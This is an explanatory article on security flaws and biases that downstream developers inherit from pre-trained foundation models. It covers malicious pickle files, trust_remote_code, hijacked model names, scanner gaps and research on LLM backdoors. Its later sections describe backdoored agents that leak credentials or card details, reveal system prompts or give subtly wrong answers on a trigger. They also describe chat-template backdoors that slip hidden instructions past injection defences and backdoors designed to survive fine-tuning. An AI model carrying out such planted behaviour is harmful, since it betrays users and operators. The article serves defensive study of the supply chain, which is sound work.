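# Security flaws and biases inherited from pre-trained foundation models, and the lack of standards for verifying them

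## What does a developer take on by building on someone else's model?

A foundation model is a machine-learning model trained on broad data so that developers can build many different products on it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for systems such as the language models BERT and GPT-3. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete until someone adapts it to a task. Adapting a model costs far less than training one. Makers also want their models to be adapted because, according to *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), training takes so many resources that a model has to serve many uses to recover the expense.

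The organisation that trains the original model is the upstream developer, and the one that builds on it is the downstream developer. The downstream developer gets the original's abilities cheaply but also inherits its security weaknesses and biases. It seldom has the training data or test results that might reveal them.

### One product, step by step

A hypothetical small software company sells insurers a claims assistant that reads a claim and its attachments, drafts a reply and recommends whether to pay. The company cannot afford to train its own language model, so it starts from one that a hobbyist published online, which is itself derived from a large laboratory's model.

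The laboratory's model is, physically, a file of numbers. Most of them are weights, the values a model learns in training and which determine its behaviour. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of one layer of a simple network as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Layer $i$ takes the list of numbers $a_{i-1}$ from the layer before, multiplies it by the weights $w_i$, adds the offsets $b_i$ and applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$. Language models use more elaborate layers, but they work on the same principle, taking in text as numbers and producing probabilities for the next word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the model's outputs and the right answers, so no engineer chooses the value of any single weight.

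In pre-training, the lab trains the model to predict missing or following words in an enormous body of text. The correct words are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. The lab then trains the model a little further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It publishes the weights but not the data or training code, which makes the model open-weight rather than open-source. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), most open foundation models are released this way.

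A developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset, such as 50,000 questions and answers about insurance. Most of the weights shift only slightly, and the model keeps most of what it learned in pre-training. Fine-tuning therefore takes relatively little compute, but flaws can also persist, because training on insurance questions does little to change behaviour that those questions never trigger.

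The developer also merges his model with a stranger's fine-tune of the same base, one that is good at summarising long documents. In the simplest form of merging, each new weight is the average of the two old ones. This needs no training data, and the result is derived from two models, each with its own history.

A third person compresses the merged model, a routine step, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits, so eight billion weights shrink from about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each to about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the largest model hub (a website where people publish and download models). It found that, among the most popular models, quantized ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Groups that mainly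 repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

The company downloads the compressed copy and trains an adapter on its own past claims. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without replacing the original weights. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights $W$ keeps $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin grids, $B$ and $A$, so it computes with $W + BA$. If $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096, the company trains 131,072 numbers for that layer instead of 16.8 million. The original weights keep their flaws, which the adapter can at best counteract.

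Finally, the company wants a version small enough for a phone. It runs 200,000 sample claims through the finished assistant and trains a much smaller model on the answers. This is called distillation, with the assistant as the teacher and the small model as the student. The student doesn't receive the teacher's weights, but it learns to imitate the teacher's answers, including the bad ones.

The assistant's lineage, the chain of models it descends from, now runs through a laboratory, two hobbyists and a repackager, and the company has no contract with any of them. Real lineages can be longer. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One modest family tree, starting from IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen direct derivatives, of which thirteen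 were quantizations and five were fine-tunes, and only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own.

What the company can learn about these ancestors comes mostly from model cards, the pages on which uploaders describe their models. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 to about 39% in 2025, by the count of Longpre and colleagues. An earlier analysis of 159,000 models, which *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites, found information about bias for only 18%. Uploaders can also leave the base model unnamed.

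### Code, planted behaviour and unintended flaws

The company can inherit three quite different things from this chain, and mixing them up leads to a lot of misplaced confidence.

A developer can inherit harmful code from someone else's model. Some model formats hold program instructions as well as numbers, and those instructions run when an engineer loads the file. They can do damage, such as copying the claimants' records to a stranger's server, before the assistant has processed any claims. This is an ordinary computer-security problem in an unfamiliar kind of file. Distillation does not pass the code on, because the student model receives only text.

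A developer can also inherit a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone planted to appear only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A backdoored claims assistant might recommend payment for every claim that contains a certain phrase and otherwise work correctly. The file may contain nothing but weights, so a scan for malicious code would find nothing. Testing can miss the backdoor too. In Gu and colleagues' definition of the attack, the user accepts a model only if it reaches a required accuracy on test data the attacker has never had access to. The attacker's model must meet that requirement and still behave differently from an honestly trained model on inputs that contain the trigger.

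A model can also have flaws that nobody intended. If the pre-training text links certain names or dialects with dishonesty, the assistant may flag claims from people with those names or dialects more often. If the model tends to follow any instruction in its input, a claimant could slip one into an attached invoice. Checking who made the model helps against malicious code and backdoors, but not against these flaws, because a reputable laboratory can publish a model with either flaw in good faith.

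The distinction between planted and unintended flaws is not always clear. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and many of the uploaders say so openly. If the hobbyist merges one of these into his insurance model and forgets to mention it, the company unintentionally inherits a change that someone else made on purpose.

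### Why a model is not an ordinary dependency

The claims assistant also relies on dozens of software libraries written by strangers, but the industry has decades of practice in managing that risk. When someone finds a vulnerability in a library, engineers can identify the faulty lines, the maintainers publish a corrected version, and the company installs it. Finding the fault and replacing the faulty part are both much harder with models.

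Finding an inherited flaw is hard because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and no single weight corresponds to "recommend payment". Bommasani and colleagues use the word emergence for behaviour that training induces implicitly and no programmer constructs. Gu and colleagues located neurons in an image classifier that responded only to the trigger they had planted, but they did it by comparing the network's activity with and without the trigger, which a downstream developer does not know. The developer therefore has to rely on testing, which covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

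Inherited flaws are also hard to repair. Each weight affects many behaviours, so an engineer usually cannot remove a flaw without changing something else. More training may suppress the flaw but disturb another behaviour. If the laboratory fixes its base model and publishes new weights, the hobbyist's fine-tune does not change. He would have to repeat his training on the new base and then his merge, the repackager would have to compress the result again, and the company would have to retrain the adapter it fitted to the old weights. Any of them may no longer be interested in doing this work.

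Models can be patched in a limited sense. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a "safety patch" for models that have already been fine-tuned, because organisations reuse third-party models without repeating the original safety work. The patch requires no further training. It addresses the general loss of safety that fine-tuning can cause, whereas a software patch is normally expected to remove one known defect with assurance that the rest is unchanged.

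Test results go out of date in the same way. An evaluation examines one particular set of weights, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that deployed models differ more from the evaluated model with each generation of derivatives, and that there is no mechanism for checking the derivatives before use. For the claims assistant, the laboratory's safety report describes the model as it was before the fine-tune, the merge, the compression and the adapter.

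### Downloaded weights or an API

The company could have used a model without downloading its weights. Many providers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface through which the company sends a claim and receives an answer.

A company that uses a model through an API doesn't load a model file, so it doesn't have to worry about malicious code inside one. The provider can watch for misuse, add filters and correct a flaw for every customer at once. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that a provider can also detect anyone who abuses its fine-tuning service to strip out safeguards, and revoke their access. None of this holds for published weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, copies spread quickly and irreversibly, users can switch off any safety tool that sits outside the model, and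 nobody can monitor use centrally.

The same control also has disadvantages for the company. The provider may alter or retire the model behind the interface, and last month's tests then apply to a model that customers can no longer buy. The company cannot examine the weights or keep a version for longer than the provider allows, and it has to send its claimants' documents to someone else's machines. A downloaded file doesn't change, so an auditor who tests it in March can test the identical file in October. Biases and unintended weaknesses are present either way, but a company that uses an API depends on the provider to find and fix them, while one that downloads the weights has to do this itself.

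### From 39 models to three million

Researchers have worried about inherited flaws for nearly as long as they have shared trained models. In 2017 the most popular source of pre-trained models was the Caffe Model Zoo, which hosted 39, mostly for recognising images. Gu and colleagues had just shown experimentally that a backdoor could survive retraining for a new task. They also examined how people found, downloaded and retrained the Zoo's models, a process they called the "model supply chain". Twenty-two entries listed no checksum, the short fingerprint that lets a user confirm that a file is the one its author published. One popular model's checksum did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues guessed that the owner had updated the file but not the checksum. They recommended that repositories require digital signatures.

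Four years later, Bommasani and colleagues widened the concern from attackers to defects of every kind. They observed that almost all leading language systems now descended from a handful of models, so an improvement in one of these could benefit the whole field and a flaw could spread just as widely. In their abstract they write that "the defects of the foundation model are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". Elsewhere they write more carefully that all AI systems "might" inherit the same biases. The difference matters because researchers can measure whether a given flaw survives adaptation, and how much of it does.

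The number of models that could inherit flaws or biases has since grown substantially. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models for 2025. By September 2026, the chip maker NVIDIA put the figure at more than 3 million, with over 18 million people and 200,000 companies using the site. Many models on the site are rarely downloaded, however. When Longpre and colleagues excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, 851,000 of 1.88 million remained, and those accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

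Derivative models cluster around a few families. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models built on Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, and 82,506 built on Google's models. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count, though the two counts may not cover the same platforms. Qwen comprises more than 460 separate models, so a flaw in one reaches only that model's descendants unless other Qwen models share the cause of the flaw.

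On 3 September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12,930,300,000. Nvidia promises that the hub will stay open to every model builder and that nobody will have to use its chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) says the thing to watch is whether the new owner steers developers towards its own products. The deal also matters for security, because whoever runs the hub decides which uploads to scan, what documentation to require and whether to insist on signatures. Nvidia describes itself as the hub's largest contributor of open models, so it would set those rules for both its own uploads and its competitors'.

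Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face is not complete. On 28 October, Stan (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is looking into the deal, in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. According to the Reuters account in NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, officials have asked whether owning the hub would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which AI models reach developers, and Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027.

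## Can a downloaded model file harm the machine that loads it?

A downloaded model file can harm the machine if loading it runs instructions that someone put inside. The risk depends on the file's format and the settings the developer uses to load it, so a careful company can avoid much of it. The weights themselves are only numbers and cannot copy a database or install a program.

The company building the claims assistant also has to worry about what comes with the weights. A model on Hugging Face is a folder that may include configuration files, program code and a template for formatting conversations. The company is also relying on the folder's address to lead to the same folder next month.

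### Pickle files and safetensors

After training a model, a program has to save the weights to disk so that another program can load them. In Python, the language of most AI development, the usual tool for this is pickle, which is also the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used AI library. Hugging Face's guide *Pickle Scanning* describes a pickle file as a stack of instructions that the loading program carries out in order.

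Most of the instructions are harmless and just put numbers in place. But to rebuild almost any kind of Python object, pickle also has instructions that import a function by name and call it. That function can be one that runs text as code, so whoever wrote the file can make the loading machine run any code they choose. In the guide's demonstration, a doctored file prints a taunt and then returns the expected data. An engineer who loaded a malicious file like this would get a working model and might not notice the attack.

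The code runs with the permissions of the program that loads the file. That might give it access to passwords and source code on an engineer's laptop, or to the claims on the insurer's server.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, removes this risk by leaving out the instructions. The file starts with a header that lists each block of weights by name, number type, dimensions and position. The rest is raw numbers. To load a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of 16-bit weights, the program looks up the grid's position and copies 33,554,432 bytes into memory. The security blog Hive Security says that the format "cannot execute code by design", because it has no way to import or call a function. A bug in the loading program could still cause harm, as it could when opening an image file, but engineers can fix it.

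Developers who have to use pickle can restrict it. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting blocks most functions, and Fickling, a tool from the security firm Trail of Bits, allows only imports on an approved list. The firm still called the use of pickle a pervasive security issue when it announced the tool's new version in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). Avoiding pickle does not remove all the risk, because some files for the Keras and TensorFlow libraries can also run code.

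Malicious code in a pickle file usually doesn't spread to fine-tuned versions of the model. If a user loads an infected model and fine-tunes it, the code runs on their machine, but saving the result normally creates a new file from the weights in memory, which don't include the code. Someone who repackages the model by copying the original file unchanged does pass the code on.

### What `trust_remote_code` permits

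Weights are useless without code that specifies how to combine them. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, includes this code for common designs. A model with a new design can include the necessary Python files in its folder, and a user who sets `trust_remote_code=True` allows the library to download and run those files.

The setting's name is accurate, because turning it on signals trust in the code but doesn't check it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites the library's documentation, which describes the setting as permission to run arbitrary code from a remote repository. Safetensors doesn't protect against this, because the code is in a separate file from the weights.

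Installing an ordinary Python package also means running a stranger's code, so the setting is not unusually risky, but developers tend to think of a model as data. They may also read the code once and later download a newer version without noticing, because the library fetches the latest version by default. Hugging Face recommends, but doesn't require, reviewing the code and then fixing the download to one commit, a saved version of the folder with its own identifier.

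### When the address leads to a different model

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's name and the model's name, and a lot of software downloads models by that address alone. In 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that anyone could register the name of an author who had deleted their account. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes what an attacker could do with a name registered this way.

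Suppose the hobbyist who made the insurance fine-tune deletes his account. The company's downloads fail, which alerts someone. If a stranger then registers the hobbyist's old username and uploads a file under the old model name, the downloads succeed again, but deliver the stranger's file.

The company might get no warning if the hobbyist had first transferred the model to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from a model's old address to its new one, so existing software keeps working. But once the old account is gone and a stranger has registered its name, the stranger's upload takes priority over the redirect.

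Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two cloud services that offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI still listed some models as verified although their authors' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the container running it, which had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The same approach worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave them the permissions of the customer's endpoint. They removed the malicious code after each test.

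Saraf and Balassiano also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose names a stranger could claim. They took over the names themselves, so the finding shows only that the projects were exposed. They told Google in February 2025, and it now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. In September 2025 they wrote that the underlying risk remained for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

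Pinning the download to a particular commit largely solves the problem, because the software then gets either that version or an error. A company can also keep its own copy. With either step, a bad file is still unsafe, and the company no longer receives corrections automatically. Signing, which ties a file to its publisher's key instead of to a name, would also help.

An attacker can also invent a convincing name instead of using an abandoned account. On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository included a script that fetched and ran password-stealing software on Windows machines. The attack relied on victims running one of the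 supplied scripts, as users of a new model often do, and did not involve the weights.

The repository was near the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but that HiddenLayer believed someone had almost certainly inflated both numbers. So the number of victims is unknown, and a high download count is poor evidence that a model is safe.

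### Chat templates

A company can get the right file from the right author in a safe format and still have a problem if an intermediary has changed the chat template. The chat template is a small program that joins the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into the single text the model takes in, with markers to show which is which. It runs every time someone sends the model a message.

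Compressed models usually come with their chat template inside the same file. The most common format is GGUF, and *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, in about 180,000 repositories. Large laboratories usually publish uncompressed weights and leave the compressing to volunteers. Whoever repackaged the claims assistant's model could have altered its template.

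The attacker Fogel and colleagues have in mind can do one thing, which is to publish a modified copy of somebody else's model. He can't retrain the model, change its weights or reach the victim's computers. Write $T(m)$ for the text that the genuine template makes from a conversation $m$, and $h$ for a hidden instruction. The modified template $T'$ then behaves like this:

$$T'(m) = \begin{cases} h + T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains the trigger} \\ T(m) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

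When the trigger is present, the model receives the hidden instruction before the company's own instructions, in the position that models are trained to give the most authority. Otherwise, the model receives its usual text, unchanged.

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the modified template, with and without the trigger, on 500 inputs per combination. Comparing the four combinations let them separate the backdoor's effect from any effect of the trigger's wording. One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions.

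Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the modified template and the trigger were both present. When only one was present, accuracy changed by 1.7 percentage points on average. The wrong answers were believable. For example, one model said Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

Another hidden instruction was to include a web address chosen by the attacker. The models did so in about 90% of triggered cases when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in the formatting and 67% when it was encoded. They never did so without the trigger. The abstract's claim of success rates above 80% therefore holds for two of the three versions. The attack worked about equally well in four programs for running models.

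None of this runs malicious code on the company's machine the way a pickle file can. An earlier flaw in one such program, llama-cpp-python, did let templates run arbitrary code, but its maintainers fixed it in 2024. The 2026 attack works on fully patched software because it only changes what the model reads. The machine is at risk if the model can take actions on it. Fogel and colleagues tested a modified model in a web-browsing agent, a program that lets the model operate a browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as normal. In five triggered trials with a programming agent, the model added a malicious script to the web application it was building.

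These demonstrations are small, and larger tests gave more mixed results. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded in 61% of triggered cases with one model, 69% with another and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Fogel and colleagues attribute the low figure to that model focusing on the user's task or running out of room while reasoning, not to refusals. Defences against instructions hidden in emails or web pages made little difference, because the template adds its instruction before any such material arrives. One defence cut the attack's success rate with one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its legitimate tasks.

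A template is readable text, unlike weights, so this backdoor is one of the easier ones to catch. A developer can extract the template and compare it line by line with the original publisher's. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for this. Many organisations customise their templates, so the comparison also turns up harmless changes, and someone still has to read the differences.

### What the hub's scanners check

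Hugging Face scans every file for known malware when someone uploads a change or visits the page, according to its *Malware Scanning* documentation. Ordinary antivirus software doesn't cover pickle exploits, so the hub also reads the list of functions that each pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones. Two outside companies provide additional scanners. Protect AI's looks for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner: Protect AI*), and JFrog's examines any code it finds to reduce false alarms (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner: JFrog*).

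False alarms matter because code in a model file is often harmless. JFrog built its scanner partly for that reason. A flag can mean only that loading the file could run code, and a developer has to read the report to learn what code.

Scanners also miss malicious files. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past Hugging Face's pickle scanner. A scanner has to predict what the loading program will do with a file, but the two don't always interpret it the same way. Hugging Face took the models down quickly, and it warns in its own guide that its scanning is "not 100% foolproof". Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, likewise warn against treating a repository scan as a guarantee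 of safety.

The modified chat templates passed for a different reason. The scanners checked for malware and dangerous file contents, and a template with an extra sentence of English contains neither. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of their altered models to Hugging Face, recorded a completed scan of one with no warnings, and then deleted them all. Before publishing, they told Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models on one's own computer. Neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

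### How many projects use flagged models

A warning on a web page helps only if developers act on it, and Nguyen and colleagues tried to find out whether they do. They took the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026, less than 1% of the models on the hub. They then searched for the models' names in public GitHub code, software packages, the records of fine-tuned models, and Spaces (web applications that Hugging Face hosts).

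| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned descendants | 136 | 419 descendants, 43 of them also flagged |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

More than a fifth of the flagged models appear in public code. One of them, a small sentiment classifier, had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Developers had fine-tuned 24 other models from it, and only four of those had moved to safetensors.

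These numbers measure exposure, and Nguyen and colleagues are clear that the numbers don't confirm any attack. The most frequently referenced model, with 976 occurrences, is a tiny file that Hugging Face made for automated testing. The flagged model with the most descendants is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from its own developer, Ultralytics. So at least some of the listed files could run code but were not made to do harm. A program may also name a model without ever loading it.

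The figures for descendants fit the expectation that harmful code is often lost when someone saves a new file. About 10% of the 419 descendants were flagged. The true share could be higher, because unscanned models can't have a flag, and most of the sentiment model's 24 descendants had not been scanned. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a listed parent, only 57 had a parent that was also flagged. This suggests that most flagged models did not inherit their problem from a parent known to have one.

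Nguyen and colleagues then studied how developers load these models. They used software to trace each flagged model's name through 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code. They searched for the most common patterns and found 809, then discarded any pattern contained in a larger one, which left 195. Some programs pass the name straight to a loading function. Others store it in a variable first, pass it to another function, or load the model only if a condition is met.

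In these patterns, the program never checked who had made the model, compared the file with a known fingerprint or cleaned it before loading. The conditions only dealt with practical matters, such as which model to use or whether a copy was already on disk. However, the search looked for common patterns, so it could have missed a check that only a few projects perform. Companies may also vet a model before it reaches the code. The result is good evidence that checking is rare in public code, but not that nobody does it.

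For 289 of the models, they compared the reported problem with the way developers loaded the file. Of 554 loading steps, 553 used a function that could trigger the problem and lacked the relevant protection. In 272 cases the function itself offered no protection against unsafe pickles, and in 261 the developer had left the protection out or switched it off. The remaining 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow. Separately, 48 steps turned on `trust_remote_code`. The figure of 261 may somewhat overstate the danger, because PyTorch made its restricted mode the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Code that omits the setting now has that protection unless it runs on an older version.

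Tools such as `npm audit` and Dependabot compare a software project's libraries with lists of known vulnerabilities and alert the developer, but warnings about a model appear only on its page. Nguyen and colleagues suggest showing the warning when a developer downloads the model. Programs written for Keras, TensorFlow, Ultralytics and several other libraries all fetch their models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so a warning built into those functions would reach many projects without developers changing their code.

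## Does a hidden backdoor survive further training?

A backdoor can survive when a developer fine-tunes the model on clean data. In recent experiments, backdoors still worked on anywhere from 0% to 100% of triggered inputs after this fine-tuning. Ordinary backdoors often faded. The most persistent were mostly those that researchers had planted very heavily or designed to last.

### The attacker, the developer and the success rate

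In these experiments, the attacker must act before the downstream developer downloads the model, either by altering a base model's weights or by adding poisoned examples to the data that someone else trains it on. The developer, unaware of this, fine-tunes the model on clean data, which contains neither the trigger nor the malicious behaviour. Once the product is running, the attacker needs to get the trigger into its input, such as an insurance claim, a web page or a code file.

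Companies do build products on other companies' weights in this way. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor. Cursor started from another company's model, Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training, fine-tuned it briefly and then used a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. Zhan and colleagues don't suggest that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor.

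The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Zhan and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x_\delta$ is an input $x$ with the trigger $\delta$ added, and $a^*$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The inner bracket is 1 if the model produces that behaviour and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages this over all inputs. If a backdoored claims assistant leaks customer records on 180 of 200 triggered claims, its attack success rate is 90%. Researchers also run the inputs without the trigger to check that the behaviour does not appear.

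An attack's success rate means little unless we know how often a clean model, one with no backdoor, does the same thing. A clean coding assistant should never upload a password file to a stranger, so even 5% is alarming. But if the attacker only wants news articles sorted into a particular category, a clean model will put some of them there anyway. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 25% for a clean model in one such test.

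The question goes back to Gu and colleagues' 2017 work on image classifiers. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) traces the later history. In 2020 Kurita, Michel and Neubig showed that a backdoor in the weights of a pre-trained language model could survive fine-tuning for a new task. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that some backdoors persisted through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. Adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and training the model against them, seemed to teach some models to recognise their triggers more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

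### What ordinary fine-tuning does

Most of the newer experiments use agents, which can do more damage than chatbots because they can send data or change files themselves.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send a user's private information to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. On τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the attack success rate stayed above 90% after thousands of clean examples. On WebArena, a set of mock websites, it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data was the poisoned dataset with the malicious examples removed. The agents also got better at their normal tasks at first, so a developer who looked only at performance would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

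However, these backdoors were unusually strong. Boisvert and colleagues used poisoning rates of 50% for τ-Bench and 25% for WebArena, far higher than the attack required. Training on the clean τ-Bench data was also a weak test, because only 70 of the 1,000 to 5,000 examples came from the airline tasks on which they tested the agents. The rest were general examples of tool use.

Zhan and colleagues found much lower survival rates in coding agents. Their backdoor made the agent upload a file of credentials when a particular comment appeared in the code it was reading. At first, the backdoor worked on all 100 triggered test cases. After 3,000 updates on clean coding examples, it worked on 8% of the test cases in a model with 3 billion weights, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion.

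Even a rate of 7% is useful to an attacker who can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance, ten triggered files would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts may not be independent, since a trigger that fails in one file may be likely to fail in the next.

Zhan and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning on clean software tasks, and the remaining backdoor barely changed. The three rates went from 8%, 20% and 7% to 7%, 20% and 8%. Boisvert and colleagues had found the same with a customer-service agent. Over three rounds of reinforcement learning, its attack success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%, while its success at normal tasks rose from 35.4% to 45.3%. They point out that the training rewarded the agent only for completing the task. An agent that completed the task while leaking the customer's data still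 got the full reward, so the training did not discourage leaks.

Wen and colleagues' result falls between the two. Their trigger is the length of the input, so there is no strange phrase to notice. When the input passes a certain length, the model reveals its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which may be confidential. They planted this behaviour with programming data and then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to about 40%. The fine-tuned model classified 91.55% of the articles correctly, against 91.68% for a model that had never had a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor.

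A length trigger can also activate without any action by the attacker, because conversations grow longer as they continue. In a separate test, before any clean fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation to an attacker once it grew long enough. The model produced a correct command to send the email in 75% of the 32 trials with the longest conversations and in 1% of the 100 trials with the shortest.

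### Backdoors designed to last

An attacker who expects developers to fine-tune his model can prepare for it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack of this kind with ordinary ones on three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The backdoor made the model refuse to answer when asked whether a film review was positive. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on clean reviews, then on mathematics and programming problems with some clean reviews mixed in.

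An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger of rare words mostly disappeared from the two larger models during further training. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, its success rate fell from 46% to 0% in the first round. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, it fell from 87% to 4% in the first round and to 2% in the second. In the smallest model, it fell only from 100% to 70% in the first round. The attack designed to last still worked 99% to 100% of the time in all three models after both rounds.

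Cui and colleagues also tested a method that edits the weights directly. The resulting backdoor worked only about half the time in the two larger models, but fine-tuning hardly affected it. In the model with 1.5 billion weights, its success rate went from 53% to 54% and then 52%. A high persistence score doesn't necessarily mean that a backdoor is dangerous. Cui and colleagues calculate persistence by dividing the final success rate by the initial one, so this backdoor scores 98% even though it fails almost half the time.

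Zhan and colleagues also tried to make their own backdoor last. They trained the backdoored models a little further, without using the imaginary developer's data, before handing them over.

| Model size | Backdoor | ASR after clean fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Designed to last | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | 20% | 20% |
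| 7 billion | Designed to last | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Designed to last | 37% | 36% |

The preparation helped at every size, but by far less than in Cui and colleagues' experiments. Planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model also cut the number of standard programming tasks it solved from 101 of 300 to 20, and the developer's training didn't repair the damage. A developer who compared the download with the original's published scores would probably have noticed the drop and had good reason to reject the model.

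### Why the results differ so much

Zhan and colleagues offer a simple account of what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. Write $L_b$ for the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model readily misbehaves on seeing the trigger. If the model's weights are $\theta$ before a clean update and $\theta'$ after it, then approximately

$$L_b(\theta') \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, G_b \cdot G_c$$

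Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $G_b$ and $G_c$ are gradients, which list how fast the backdoor's loss and the clean task's loss would rise as each weight increases. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results shows whether learning the backdoor and learning the clean task push the weights in the same direction. Learning the clean task weakens the backdoor if the total is negative, strengthens it if the total is positive, and has little effect on it if the total is close to zero.

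Whether a backdoor survives further training depends on how strong it was at the start, how far training moves the weights, and whether the clean data affects the same behaviour. Experiments give some evidence on each factor.

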